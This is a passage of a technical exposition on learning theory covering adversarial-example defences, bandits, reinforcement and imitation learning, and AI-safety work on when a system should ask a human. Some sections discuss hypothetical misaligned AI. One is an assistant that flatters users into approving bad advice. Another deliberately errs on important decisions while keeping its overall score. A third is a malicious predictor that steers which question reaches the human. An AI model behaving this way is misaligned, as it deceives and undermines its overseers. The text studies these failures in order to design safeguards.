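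The table gives the share of images classified correctly under attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The attacker could change each colour value by at most 8 out of 255. "Adversarial training" means training on altered images. The last column gives the lowest result from any attack in the study.

| Defence | Network without the defence | With the defence, standard attack | With the defence, strongest attack |
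|---|---|---|---|
| RMC, on an ordinary network | 0.0% | 94.2% | 8.0% |
| RMC, after adversarial training | 44.3% | 77.9% | 39.6% |
| DENT, after adversarial training | 58.0% | 78.8% | 59.3% |
| DANN | 0.0% | 66.6% | 5.5% |
| Adversarial training repeated for each batch | 45.3% | 72.1% | 54.1% |

RMC retrains the network on training images similar to each test image, DENT adjusts it to make its predictions on the test images more confident, and DANN trains it to represent training and test images in similar ways. Chen and colleagues tested DENT on seven networks, and under the strongest attack its effect ranged from a loss of 0.6 percentage points to a gain of 2.4. Repeating adversarial training with fresh randomness kept a gain of about nine points, so adapting to the batch can sometimes help.

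None of these results contradicts Goldwasser and colleagues' theorem, because the theorem applies to learners that may reject examples, and the defences in the table have to label every image.

Chen and colleagues also attacked URejectron, using images of traffic signs. It blocked one standard attack, but another produced altered images that it accepted and the network misclassified. The theorem assumes an exact oracle that searches the whole class for rules that disagree on the test batch, but the experiment used Goldwasser and colleagues' simplified implementation, which relies on a trained network to tell training images from test images. If that network misses the difference, nothing is rejected. The theorem also needs n to be much larger than d. For a network with millions of parameters, d can easily exceed the number of training images, and ε* is then above 100%, so the theorem gives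 no guarantee.

URejectron also rejected all the harmless images that Chen and colleagues had slightly brightened. The theorem permits this because it limits rejections only for images from the training distribution, and the brightened images came from a different one. A driver-assistance system that stopped reading signs whenever the light changed would be of little use, but it would still satisfy the guarantee.

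## Reinforcement learning, where the learner's actions shape the examples

In *reinforcement learning*, the learner takes actions instead of predicting labels. At each step it observes a *state*, such as where the lifts in a building are and which buttons people have pressed. It then chooses an action, receives a *reward* and moves to a new state that depends on the action. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every state. The learner competes with the best policy in a class, as it competed earlier with the best rule in H.

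In reinforcement learning, the examples are states, which are hard to cover with either independent sampling or a list fixed in advance. Even a million states collected under one policy may not represent the states that another policy reaches. A list fixed in advance would have to include every state that any choice of actions could reach. With two actions per step, a 20-step episode has 2^20 possible action sequences, or about a million.

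### One-step problems

In a *contextual bandit*, each episode lasts one step, so the action has no effect on the next state. For example, a news site uses some facts about a visitor (the *context*) to choose which of K articles to show, then records whether the visitor clicks. The only new difficulty is that the site can't observe whether the visitor would have clicked on a different article.

The EXP4 algorithm, from the 1990s, handles it by combining multiplicative weights with importance weighting. It keeps a weight for each of N policies and does the following in each round.

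1. Choose an action at random, giving each action a probability q equal to the share of the weight on policies that recommend it.
2. Observe the loss of the chosen action and divide it by q. Count the loss of every other action as 0.
3. Multiply each policy's weight by e^(−η·loss), using the estimated loss of the action it recommended.

As with label purchases, the estimates are right on average, but they fluctuate more when there are more actions. An action with probability q adds at most q × q × (1/q)² = 1 to the average squared loss in the proof, so K actions add at most K. The regret is therefore at most (ln N)/η + ηKT/2, and the best η gives

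√(2KT ln N).

For ten articles, 1,024 policies and a million visitors, the bound is about 11,800 lost clicks, or 1.2% of visits. It holds for any sequence of contexts, including one an adaptive adversary chooses. But EXP4 updates every policy's weight in every round, which is impossible with 2^1,000 policies.

EXP4 also needs a finite class. If exactly one of two actions is right, the reward for either one reveals the label, so the binary-search attack still works against thresholds.

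If contexts and rewards are independent draws from one distribution, the learner can replace the N weights with calls to an ERM oracle, which here returns the policy with the highest estimated reward on past data. A simple method experiments with random actions in some rounds and otherwise follows the oracle's policy, but its regret grows like T^(2/3). Agarwal, Hsu and colleagues (2014), in *Taming the Monster*, achieved the √T rate with very few calls. Their algorithm picks actions by drawing from a short list of policies, which it recomputes only occasionally. The list has to satisfy two conditions:

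- most of the probability goes to policies with low estimated regret, and
- for every promising policy, the actions it recommends have enough probability, on average over past contexts, to keep its reward estimate accurate.

The oracle finds a policy that violates the second condition, the algorithm gives that policy more probability, and these steps repeat until no policy violates the condition. Agarwal and colleagues' method needs on the order of √(KT/ln N) oracle calls, or about 1,200 for the million visitors above, while an earlier algorithm with the same regret needed on the order of T^5.

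Independence matters in the second condition because past contexts have to represent future ones. An adversary could choose contexts on which a learner using the short list never tries a good policy's action. *An Improved Relaxation for Oracle-Efficient Adversarial Contextual Bandits* (2023) describes the general problem: methods for random data rely on learning the environment, and there is none to learn when an adversary chooses the data.

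*Efficient Algorithms for Adversarial Contextual Learning* (Syrgkanis, Krishnamurthy and Schapire, 2016) gives an algorithm for the transductive version, where the learner sees the set of contexts in advance but an adaptive adversary picks their order and the rewards. In each round, the learner invents one example with random losses for each context, adds these examples to its past data, and follows the policy that the oracle returns. As in the smoothed setting, the noise makes it hard to predict which of several nearly tied policies the oracle will return.

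The learner also needs the probability q of its chosen action for importance weighting, but no formula gives q because it depends on how the oracle responds to the noise. The learner therefore redraws the noise until the oracle returns a policy that picks the same action again. This takes 1/q attempts on average, so the learner multiplies the loss by the number of attempts instead of dividing by q. Because each of the K actions is chosen with its own probability q and then needs 1/q attempts on average, the expected number of attempts per round is at most K.

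The following table gives the growth rates, with figures for K = 10, N = 1,024 and T = 1,000,000. It leaves out constants and minor logarithmic factors.

| Method | What it assumes | Regret | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXP4 | A finite class; any contexts and rewards | √(KT ln N), about 8,300 | N weight updates per round |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Independent contexts and rewards | √(KT ln N), about 8,300 | About 1,200 oracle calls in total |
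| Syrgkanis and colleagues | A set of contexts known in advance; any order and rewards | T^(3/4)·√(K ln N), about 263,000 | About K oracle calls per round on average, and at most about √(KT) |

The last method's regret is lower when contexts repeat. With D distinct contexts, it is of order D^(1/4)·√(KT ln N), or about 83,000 for D = 10,000. *Improved Regret Bounds for Oracle-Based Adversarial Contextual Bandits* (2016) lowered the general rate to (KT)^(2/3)·(ln N)^(1/3), or about 89,000 in the example. The paper left open whether an oracle-based method could match EXP4's rate and how to handle contexts that are both adversarial and unknown.

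Syrgkanis and colleagues can handle unknown contexts for some classes. They call a set of contexts a *separator* if every two policies disagree on at least one context in it. The learner can attach its invented losses to the contexts in the separator instead of the real ones. For conjunctions of n features, n contexts are enough. The regret then grows like T^(2/3), but it also grows with the size of the separator. A separator for thresholds needs one context between every two neighbouring cut-offs.

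### Testing every policy on the same simulations

With more than one step, the learner has to estimate a policy's *value*, meaning its expected total reward over an episode of H steps. The goal of *agnostic policy learning* is to find a policy whose value is within ε of the best in the class, even if every policy in the class is far from optimal. (H stands for the number of steps from here on.)

In classification, a learner can use one labelled example to test every rule at once, but in reinforcement learning it can use an episode to test only the policies that would have taken the same actions. Two policies may choose different actions at the first step. A learner that runs each policy separately needs a number of episodes proportional to the number of policies.

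In *Approximate Planning in Large POMDPs via Reusable Trajectories*, Kearns, Mansour and Ng found a way to reuse simulations. They assume a simulator that can produce a random next state and reward for any state and action. For example, an engineer designing a lift controller might have a simulator that generates random passengers. The learner builds a *trajectory tree* as follows.

1. Put the starting state at the top.
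2. Call the simulator once for each action, and add the resulting states as branches.
3. Do the same for every new state, until the tree is H steps deep.

Any policy follows one path down the tree, and the total reward along that path is an unbiased estimate of the policy's value. Averaging these totals over many trees gives an estimate for every policy in the class.

The method restores the guarantee for independent examples by treating a whole tree as one example. The trees are independent of each other, and they don't depend on any policy because they contain the consequences of every action. If the total reward is between 0 and 1 and there are a billion policies, about 4,900 trees are enough to estimate all their values to within 0.05, with 95% confidence.

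A finite VC dimension is also enough. With two actions and 20 steps, each tree has about a million states where a policy must choose an action, so 5,000 trees have about 5 billion. Thresholds can label those states in only about 5 billion ways, so the infinite class of thresholds requires roughly as many trees as a class of a billion policies.

The difficulty is the size of the trees. Each takes about 2.1 million simulator calls, and together they take about 10 billion. That is far fewer than the roughly 100 trillion needed to test the billion policies separately, but ten more steps would make each tree about a thousand times larger. In practice, a search can build just the branches that the policies under consideration would visit.

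Without a simulator, the learner can choose every action at random and use importance weighting. A given policy would have taken the same actions as the learner in only one in A^H episodes, where A is the number of actions, so each matching episode counts A^H times. For A = 2 and H = 20, that is about one in a million. Kearns and colleagues prove that for random episodes that always begin at the starting state, as with the trees, the amount of data grows in proportion to the VC dimension but exponentially with H.

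### When the number of steps causes an exponential cost

Even thresholds, a class of VC dimension 1, can require exponentially many episodes. Suppose the first state is 0.5. Action 1 leads to 0.25, and action 0 leads to 0.75. Each later action also leads to the midpoint of the remaining cut-offs, as in the binary-search attack. Each of the roughly one million possible sequences of 20 actions then matches some threshold. If only one of these sequences, unknown to the learner, ends in a reward, the learner needs about half a million episodes on average to find it.

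Jia, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?*, measure this difficulty by the *spanning capacity* C. This is the largest number of state–action pairs that the policies in the class can reach at any one step, in any environment where actions have non-random consequences. For the thresholds above, C = 2^20. In general, C is at most A^H and at most the number of policies.

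They prove that the learner needs at least order C/ε² calls to a simulator and at most order H·C·ln N/ε², ignoring the dependence on the confidence level.

With two actions, a small Littlestone dimension L keeps C small. In the free-label game, Ben-David and colleagues represented each rule by a list of at most L rounds in which Littlestone's algorithm would be wrong. In an environment without randomness, such a list fixes every action and therefore the whole path, so there are at most

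C(H,0) + C(H,1) + … + C(H,L)

paths. Policies that take action 1 in a single state and action 0 everywhere else have L = 1, so over 20 steps they can follow at most 21 paths, however many states there are. Jia and colleagues also find a capacity of H + 1 for this class.

A learner without a simulator can also use this structure. Each of these one-state policies takes action 1 at most once per episode, so its actions match one of 21 patterns. If the learner follows a randomly chosen pattern in each episode, at least one in 21 episodes on average provides information about any given policy. Jia and colleagues extend the idea to classes they call *sunflowers*, in which every policy behaves like one of a few core policies except in a small number of special states.

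A small spanning capacity is not enough by itself when the learner has no simulator. Jia and colleagues construct a problem in which each episode begins in one of 2^(2H) "combination locks", about a trillion for H = 20. In some locks, a particular sequence of actions raises the expected reward. A learner with a simulator can return to the same lock and try different actions, but a learner without one almost never sees the same lock twice. For a suitable class and accuracy, the simulator reduces the number of samples needed from exponential in H to exponential in roughly √H.

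### What resets and simulators can restore

*The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari, 2025) examines which kinds of access to the environment make agnostic policy learning efficient. Its examples are *Block MDPs*, environments with a few hidden states that each produce many different observations. A robot in a house might be in one of ten rooms but never see the same camera image twice. Each image belongs to only one room, but the robot isn't told which.

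| Access | What the learner can do | Episodes or samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Local simulator | Return to any state it has already visited | Exponential in H for some problems |
| Full simulator | Try any action in any state it names | Exponential in H for some problems |
| Reset distribution | Start from random states that cover the environment well | Exponential in H for some problems |
| Local simulator and reset distribution | Both | Polynomial in H for Block MDPs, under a condition on the resets |

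The exponential lower bounds are for deterministic learners that return a policy from the class.

A full simulator fails because the learner doesn't know which states to ask about. In the hard problem, a single sequence of actions leads to the reward, and any deviation leads to a "bad" hidden state. Observations from the bad state outnumber good observations by 2^H to 1, so the learner almost never finds a good one by guessing. A well-chosen set of reset states would solve the problem, but the learner can't construct it.

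A reset distribution fails for a different reason. Krishnamurthy and colleagues add "distractor" states that the learner can never reach from the real start. The last action is rewarded in the opposite way there. At the later steps, a reset gives a good state with probability 1/4, a distractor with probability 1/4 and a bad state with probability 1/2. From a bad state, the reward is always a fair coin toss between 0 and 1. The correct sequence of actions then earns

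1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/2

on average. Every other fixed sequence also earns 1/2, so the rewards say nothing about which sequence is correct.

A learner that can also return to states it has visited can separate these cases. It resets to a random observation near the end of an episode and repeats the same last action several times. The reward is always 1, always 0 or a mixture, depending on the hidden state. The learner can then use what it learned about the last step to identify states one step earlier, and continue backwards.

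Krishnamurthy and colleagues' algorithm develops this idea into a *policy emulator*, a small model that gives nearly the right value for every policy in the class but doesn't otherwise have to match the environment. The number of samples the algorithm needs grows polynomially with the number of hidden states, actions and steps, and with the logarithm of the number of policies.

The resets must satisfy a strong coverage condition. After any state and action, no next state may be more than C_push times as likely as it is under the reset distribution. This is the smoothed adversary's condition with C_push in place of 1/σ. It limits how likely any action is to lead to a state that the resets rarely produce.

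Programmers can often supply both kinds of reset in a video game or software simulation, but a hospital can't return a patient to last week's condition to test another drug.

### Learning from an expert on the learner's own states

In *imitation learning*, an expert demonstrates the right actions, so the learner does not have to search for rewards. The learner can treat copying the expert as classification, with the states as examples and the expert's actions as labels, but the states still depend on whether the expert or the learner is acting.

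Suppose the learner watches an expert driver and learns to copy the expert's action in all but a fraction ε of the states the expert visits. After its first mistake, the car may reach a state the expert never visits, where the learner has no training and may keep making mistakes. An episode of T steps gives the learner about T chances to make a first mistake, which can lead to up to T more. The expected number of mistakes can therefore be of order T²ε. For T = 100 and ε = 0.001, that is 10 mistakes instead of the 0.1 expected in ordinary classification.

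*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed an algorithm called DAgger ("Dataset Aggregation") to prevent this.

1. Collect states while the expert acts, and train a policy to copy the expert on them.
2. Let the learner's current policy act, and record the states it visits.
3. Ask the expert what it would have done in each of those states, and add the answers to the dataset.
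4. Train a new policy on the whole dataset and return to step 2.

The analysis treats the environment as an online adversary. In each iteration, the learner picks a policy, and the learner's loss is the rate at which that policy disagrees with the expert on the states the policy visits. The next set of states depends on the learner's next policy, but the regret guarantee still applies because it holds for every sequence. Ross and colleagues count all the episodes under one policy as a single online example.

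Let ε_N be the average loss of the best single policy in the class on all the states from N iterations. If the learner's average regret is γ, its policies have an average loss of at most ε_N + γ on their own states. At least one of them must therefore do that well on the states it actually visits. Its extra cost compared with the expert is then at most

u·T·(ε_N + γ),

where u is the most that a single wrong action can cost if the expert takes over afterwards. With u = 1, T = 100 and ε_N = 0.001, the cost approaches 0.1 as γ shrinks.

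This guarantee has three requirements. First, the class has to be learnable against an adversary. A finite VC dimension does not ensure this in general when policies choose between two actions and the loss counts mistakes. Second, because step 4 picks the policy that best fits the past, an adversary can exploit it by keeping two policies nearly tied. Ross and colleagues therefore assume a *strongly convex* loss, which curves upwards around its minimum, so that each new batch moves the best policy only slightly. Third, some policy in the class has to copy the expert well on the states that the learner visits, including those it reaches by mistake. Otherwise ε_N stays large, however long the learner trains.

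The first demand is stricter than necessary in some environments. In the 20-step midpoint environment, suppose the expert uses a threshold and the learner always picks a threshold that fits its data. In each iteration, the learner either follows the expert's path to the end or learns the right action at the first point where it left the path. After at most 20 corrections, it follows the whole path. An adversary could continue the binary search forever, but this environment stops after 20 steps.

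DAgger needs many labels. Ross and colleagues' main bound uses on the order of T iterations, each producing at least T states for the expert to label. For T = 1,000, that is about a million labels, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The value of u also depends on whether the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the episode, u can be as large as T, and the bound is again of order T²ε. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) studies learners that avoid such mistakes by asking for help.

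### Actions that change later episodes

Dividing time into episodes makes the problem easier if each episode starts afresh. When an action in one episode affects the next, a learner can have low regret and still perform very poorly.

Suppose a factory's control program can run a machine fast, for a reward of 10 per episode, or slowly, for a reward of 9. Each fast run causes wear that lowers the reward of every later episode by 0.1, at either speed. In any episode, running fast earns 1 more than running slowly, so a program that always runs fast has no regret on the sequence that occurred. Over 100 episodes it earns 505, while a program that always ran slowly would have earned 900.

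*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) introduced *policy regret* to count this loss. It compares what the learner earned with what it would have earned by following another policy from the beginning, given how the adversary would have responded to that policy. The program's policy regret is at least 395. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) also criticizes ordinary regret for having no natural interpretation against an adaptive adversary.

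No learner can guarantee low policy regret against an adversary that remembers all of the learner's past actions. Suppose there are two actions, and the adversary secretly picks one at random. If the learner takes that action in the first round, it suffers a loss of 1 in every later round, whatever it does. Otherwise, its loss is 0 in every later round. The learner takes the bad action first with probability 1/2, so its expected policy regret over T rounds is about T/2.

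Arora and colleagues show that learning is possible if the adversary's response depends only on the last m actions. The learner repeats each action for a block of rounds longer than m. After the first m rounds of a block, the adversary responds as if the learner had always taken that action, so the average loss in the block is nearly the loss from always taking it.

Longer blocks reduce the share of misleading rounds but leave the learner fewer chances to change its action. With T rounds and blocks of length b, a learner whose regret is normally √T has a regret of √(T/b) blocks, or √(Tb) rounds. The first m rounds of each block add up to mT/b more. Balancing the two terms gives a regret of order m^(1/3)·T^(2/3). For m = 1 and a million rounds, the best block length is about 100, and the regret is about 20,000 instead of 1,000, ignoring constants. The learner must also keep using a bad action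 for up to 100 rounds.

### Comparing learners on a fixed sequence

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that ignoring some effects of an action can be useful. In Arbital's *Online guarantees and AI control*, he considers a learner that receives an input, chooses an output and is then told a function f that gives a score to every possible output. A person might write f after seeing what the learner did, so the output could influence the scores. He distinguishes two guarantees:

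- For any fixed sequence of inputs and score functions, the learner does almost as well as the best algorithm in the class.
- For any fixed sequence of inputs and rules that determine how the score function depends on the output, the learner does almost as well as the best algorithm in the class.

Suppose an assistant can either give good advice or flatter the user into approving of bad advice. The first guarantee takes the user's scores as fixed, so the assistant gets no credit for changing them. Under the second, it gets full credit for successful flattery. Christiano thinks the first guarantee is typically easier to achieve and more useful for controlling AI systems. Its disadvantage, as in the factory example, is that it also ignores side effects the user would care about.

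Arbital's *Problem*, another of Christiano's essays, applies the idea to whole episodes. A learner is competitive with a policy if, on every sequence of episodes, its total reward is almost as high as the policy would get by acting in each episode. Christiano calls it apparently optimistic to assume that the learner maximizes its performance in each episode separately and ignores how episodes affect each other.

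Even without such effects, a system can satisfy a guarantee about its total score while failing on important decisions. Christiano imagines a system that only has to match human predictions overall but is much better than people at predicting some trivial detail. It could gain a point each time it gets the detail right and lose one by deliberately answering wrongly whenever a decision is important, and its total would still match the human's. He suggests comparing the system with improved versions of itself, such as one that defers to a human on important decisions, though he calls this solution unsatisfying.

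### When only some episodes have a score

Rewards can be as hard to obtain as labels. Christiano has proposed *semi-supervised reinforcement learning*, in which the learner sees the reward in only a few episodes but should perform well in all of them.

If chance decides which episodes to score, the random-purchase method from label-efficient prediction carries over. Someone scores each episode with probability p, and the learner divides each observed loss by p. In a contextual bandit, this multiplies the fluctuations in EXP4's estimates by 1/p. With m = pT scores on average, the regret bound is

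T·√(2K ln N / m).

For two actions, 1,024 policies and a million rounds, a learner that sees 10,000 scores has regret of at most about 5.3% of rounds. The bound was 3.7% for a learner that saw the right answer each time it requested a label.

The regret bound rises sharply in longer episodes if each score tests only the policy that the learner ran, because the 1,024 policies then replace the K actions in the formula. Even with a score for every episode, the bound is 11.9% of the maximum reward. With only 10,000 scores, it exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. According to Arbital, regret is typically logarithmic in the size of the class when a learner can evaluate policies it isn't using, and linear when it has to try each one.

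Whether an episode is scored must also be unpredictable, as label requests had to be. Tossing the coin after the episode ends ensures this. Every episode must have some chance of being scored. If people can evaluate only easy tasks, importance weighting can't estimate performance on hard ones, because their probability p of being scored is zero. Christiano raises a similar objection to training a system on questions with known answers and expecting it to answer others correctly. Many models fit the known answers, and the training data can't show which of them people want.

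People often find it easier to compare two outcomes than to score each one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and asked which was better. They trained a reward model on the answers and used it to train the agent. Agents trained this way learned Atari games and simulated robot movements without access to the true reward, using human feedback on less than 1% of their interactions with the environment.

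They trained several reward models and asked about the pairs of clips on which the models disagreed most, much as CAL requests labels only where the surviving rules disagree. In some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

The clips come from the agent's current policy, which changes as the reward model changes, so they are neither independent draws nor a list fixed in advance. The reward model also assumes that people prefer clips with a higher total reward and choose the other clip at a rate given by a fixed formula. Like the linear noise model for KWIK learners, this assumption restricts the labels but not the examples. If people's answers don't fit it, disagreement between reward models is no longer a reliable guide to where another answer would help. Choosing some of the queries at random protects against this but saves fewer queries.

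## Deciding when to ask a human

An AI system that imitates a person can answer far more questions than the person has time to check. Christiano posed the open problem of choosing which questions to check in *Active learning for opaque, powerful predictors*, published on Arbital.

### One human answer a day

Each day, the system answers N = 100,000 questions by predicting what a human would say. The human has time to answer only one of them. A day is bad if any prediction is unacceptable, and the aim is to have as few bad days as possible.

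Christiano scores predictions by *log loss*. If the predictor gave probability p to the human's actual answer, it loses log₂(1/p) bits. A probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit, and a probability of 1/1,024 costs 10 bits. He makes two assumptions:

- There is a good predictor, and the system's predictions are acceptable on any day when its expected total loss is less than 1 bit above the good predictor's.
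- On any sequence of training examples, the system's total loss is at most R = 10 bits above the good predictor's.

The second assumption is a regret bound. A system can satisfy it by averaging 1,024 predictors, one of them good, with weights that start equal and are updated by Bayes' rule. The average gives every sequence of answers at least 1/1,024 of the probability that the good predictor gives it, so the system's total loss is at most log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits higher than the good predictor's.

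Suppose the human answers a randomly chosen question each day. On a bad day, the system's expected loss over all 100,000 questions is at least 1 bit too high, so its loss on a random question is at least 1/100,000 of a bit too high on average. The excess on the questions the human answers can add up to only 10 bits. The expected number of bad days is therefore at most

10 ÷ (1/100,000) = 1,000,000,

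or N·R in general. That is about 2,700 years. (This assumes that the system does not beat the good predictor on other days, which would let it offset later losses.)

Christiano doubts that any method can guarantee fewer than min(2^R, N) bad days, which is about 1,000 here. His hard case has many equally likely models that each make one unusual prediction. Suppose the same 100,000 questions come up every day, and each of 1,024 models gives an unusual answer to a different question. If model 57 is right, the models' average assigns probability 1/1,024 to the correct answer to its question. Every day is then bad until the human answers that question. As with the one-point rules, the human's answer to any other question eliminates at most one model.

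Going through the special questions one by one takes up to about 1,000 days to find the right one. Random checking takes 100,000 days on average.

### Explicit models and opaque ones

A system that keeps an explicit list of models can reach the conjectured minimum. Each day, it asks the human a question on which the remaining models disagree. If the models make definite predictions, the answer eliminates at least one of them. If no such question exists, all the remaining models agree with the good model and the day is good. With 1,024 models, there are at most 1,023 bad days.

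A neural network has no such list to inspect. Suppose it gives a probability of 1/2 to each answer on two questions. On the first, the human chooses at random, so the good predictor also loses 1 bit, and the system learns nothing from checking the answer. On the second, the human always gives the same answer. The good predictor predicts it correctly, but the network hasn't learned it yet, so checking is useful. The network's output is the same for both questions, so a system that checked wherever its own loss was highest could choose questions like the first every day.

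Christiano considered using the predictor to find questions that it will answer badly, but concluded that this runs into the same difficulty. The useful quantity is the gap between the system's loss and the good predictor's, and he saw no clear way to estimate it without access to the models. He would accept strong assumptions to solve the problem, such as that a predictor can forecast its own errors.

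The questions in this problem come independently from a fixed distribution, but a solution must work even if an adversary chooses where the predictor goes wrong.

Christiano's page on Arbital also describes a harder version, in which the system answers a question by asking itself smaller ones. To estimate the number of 100-bit primes, it might ask how many begin with 10, then how many begin with 101, and so on. With one question for every string of up to 100 bits, N is about 2.5 × 10^30. An error on any of these questions can spread up to the final answer. A bound of N·R days is useless here, which is one reason he wants a bound that does not depend on N.

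### Preventing a bad predictor from choosing the question

Searching for disagreement creates its own risk. If one of the models is malicious, it can agree with the others on ordinary questions and disagree on some strange question that would do harm if put to the human. A system that looks for the most disputed question will then find that one and ask it.

Jessica Taylor proposed a remedy in *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors*. The system has n predictors, at least one of which is good, and takes questions in the order they arrive.

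1. Compare the answers of the predictors that have scored well so far.
2. If they disagree significantly, ask the human, give the human's answer, and score every predictor on it.
3. If they agree, give their shared answer.

A malicious predictor can wait for a particular question to come up, but it can't invent one. Taylor argues that the ability to wait gives it little power, because asking a question that arises naturally is unlikely to cause harm if the rest of the system is well designed.

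The scheme resembles KWIK learning, and Taylor hoped to prove that the number of human answers grows roughly in proportion to n. With definite answers and no noise, the KWIK argument gives a bound of n − 1 human answers. But the scheme uses an explicit list of predictors, so it does not solve the opaque case. It also needs the human's answer immediately. In the example with 1,024 models, all the disputed questions can arrive on the first day, when the human has time for only one.

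Taylor suggested reducing such delays by predicting which disputed questions will come up and asking a human about them early. The search for these questions has to be weak, because if it examined the predictors' internal workings or tried a huge number of questions, a malicious predictor could again influence which question the human sees.

### Whether independence is too much to assume

In their 2016 agenda, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, Taylor and colleagues argue that independent examples are "far too strong" an assumption for highly capable systems. They illustrate this with a well-known parable about a neural network that the US Army trained to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones. In the training pictures, the Soviet tanks were all in sunshine and the American ones were all under cloud, so the network learned to classify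 by brightness. Taylor and colleagues want a classifier that detects that its training pictures include no Soviet tanks under cloud and requests a label for one.

With independent examples, such a mistake is rare if Soviet tanks under cloud are rare. But Taylor and colleagues also imagine that the Soviets learn about the classifier and start disguising their tanks. The examples then depend on the system, so the guarantees no longer apply.

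Taylor and colleagues also consider *conformal prediction*, which returns a set of possible labels that contains the right one about 95% of the time. It requires the examples to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the same examples is equally likely, and they consider this only slightly weaker than independence. They also object to the 5% failure rate, since even a single error could be highly undesirable. KWIK avoids both problems but requires one of the learner's hypotheses to be correct, and its agnostic version can need exponentially many labels.

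In 2017, Taylor wrote in *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda* (the 2016 agenda) that this line of thinking "seems like a dead end", though without high confidence or a proof that the approach must fail. Taylor explained that the agenda's problems were very difficult and that it was often unclear what mathematical statement would count as a solution.

Christiano argues in *low stakes alignment* that changing data need not be a serious problem if the system keeps retraining. It may perform badly for a while after a change, but it eventually adapts. If no single decision matters much, the bad decisions it makes before adapting do little total harm. Formally, this is like an online regret bound, which holds even when the examples are not independent. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, has such a bound when the loss is convex. There is little comparable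 theory for neural networks, though Christiano thinks the evidence is consistent with such a bound holding for them in practice.

The main objection concerns decisions where one error is a disaster. *Learning Theory*, a list of research problems from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that online training bounds only average performance, so single errors can still occur. For example, the bound for multiplicative weights with 1,024 rules allows about 1,860 more mistakes than the best rule makes in a million decisions, and it does not limit when they happen. If the learner has made 860 extra mistakes in the first 999,000 decisions, it can get all of the last 1,000 wrong without exceeding the bound.

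Retraining also requires correct answers. If a human can check only one decision in 100,000, then by Christiano's calculation a regret of 10 bits on the checked decisions can mean as many as a million bad days.

So online learning can replace independence when some mistakes are acceptable. When even one mistake is unacceptable, neither online learning nor independence is enough, because the error rate of ε guaranteed under independence is an average, as the online guarantee is.

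### Asking a mentor to avoid catastrophe

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, changed the objective to deal with such mistakes. In each round, the agent sees an input and either chooses an action or asks a *mentor*, who shows what they would do. The payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, provided none has happened yet. The probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether is therefore the product of the payoffs, and

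regret = (the mentor's product) − (the agent's product).

Both this and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help have to approach zero as the number of rounds T grows. A low average risk is not enough, because an agent with a payoff of 0.999 in each of 1,000 rounds has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

The agent never observes the payoffs, since in practice people see whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. It therefore needs a way to apply the mentor's advice to new inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*: if the agent responds to input x with the action the mentor chose for input x′, the payoff differs from that of the mentor's action for x by at most L times the distance between x and x′. With L = 1 and a distance of 0.001, using the action chosen for x′ adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe.

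They prove that, even with this assumption, an agent that asks in a vanishing share of rounds can have regret close to 1, meaning that the mentor certainly avoids catastrophe while the agent almost certainly causes one. The construction works as follows for L = 1, a million rounds and 1,000 questions.

1. Divide the interval from 0 to 1 into 10,000 equal sections, and toss a coin to decide which of two actions is safe in each.
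2. Give the safe action a payoff of 1. Let the other action's payoff fall from 1 at the edges of a section to 1 − 1/20,000 in the middle.
3. Draw every input uniformly from the interval.

The agent asks no questions in at least 9,000 sections and has to guess in each. It takes the wrong action about 450,000 times, with an average risk of catastrophe of 1/40,000 each time. If catastrophes could repeat, the expected number would be about 11, so the chance of avoiding any catastrophe is about 1 in 75,000. By the usual measure, which adds up the payoffs, a regret of about 11 in a million rounds would be excellent.

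Asking for help can fail even when the inputs are independent, as they are in this construction. It fails here because the mentor may follow any of 2^10,000 policies. In general, the number of sections has to grow with T, so no class of finite VC dimension contains all the mentor's possible policies.

### Limiting both the number and the cost of mistakes

Plaut and colleagues also give an algorithm for when the mentor's policy belongs to a known class Π. It requires either that Π have finite VC dimension and the inputs be smoothed, or that Π have finite Littlestone dimension, in which case an adversary may choose the inputs freely. The agent runs multiplicative weights on a finite list of stand-in policies.

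1. With a small probability, ask the mentor whatever the input is, and use the answer to update the weights.
2. Otherwise, pick a policy at random according to the weights and see which action it recommends.
3. Look through the saved answers for a similar input where the mentor took that action. If there is none, ask the mentor and save the answer.
4. If there is one, take the action.

The random questions keep mistakes rare, as in label-efficient prediction. Step 3 limits the risk each mistake adds, because the mentor has already taken the same action on a similar input. Suppose one number describes each input and the game lasts a million rounds. Ignoring constants, logarithms and the factors for d, L and σ, the agent makes about 100 mistakes, each adding at most 0.0001 to the risk, for a total of about 1%. The agent asks about 100,000 questions, most of them at random.

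The method does not work in every setting where ordinary learning is possible. If any departure from the mentor's action were fatal, the agent would have to avoid every mistake. Plaut and colleagues show that success is then impossible in general, even with smoothed inputs and a finite VC dimension.

They left open whether finite VC dimension is enough when an adversary chooses the inputs, but they found that it is for some classes with infinite Littlestone dimension. The binary-search attack shows how local generalization can help. Each new midpoint is half as far from the nearest earlier examples as the previous midpoint was. The attack can still make the agent err in half the rounds, but once the mentor has answered 20 midpoints and taken both actions at least once, the total loss from all later mistakes is at most about L/1,000,000.

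### Why this is not an agnostic guarantee

The mentor does not have to be good, because regret compares the agent only with the mentor. But the mentor's policy must be in Π, which makes predicting the mentor's actions a realizable problem.

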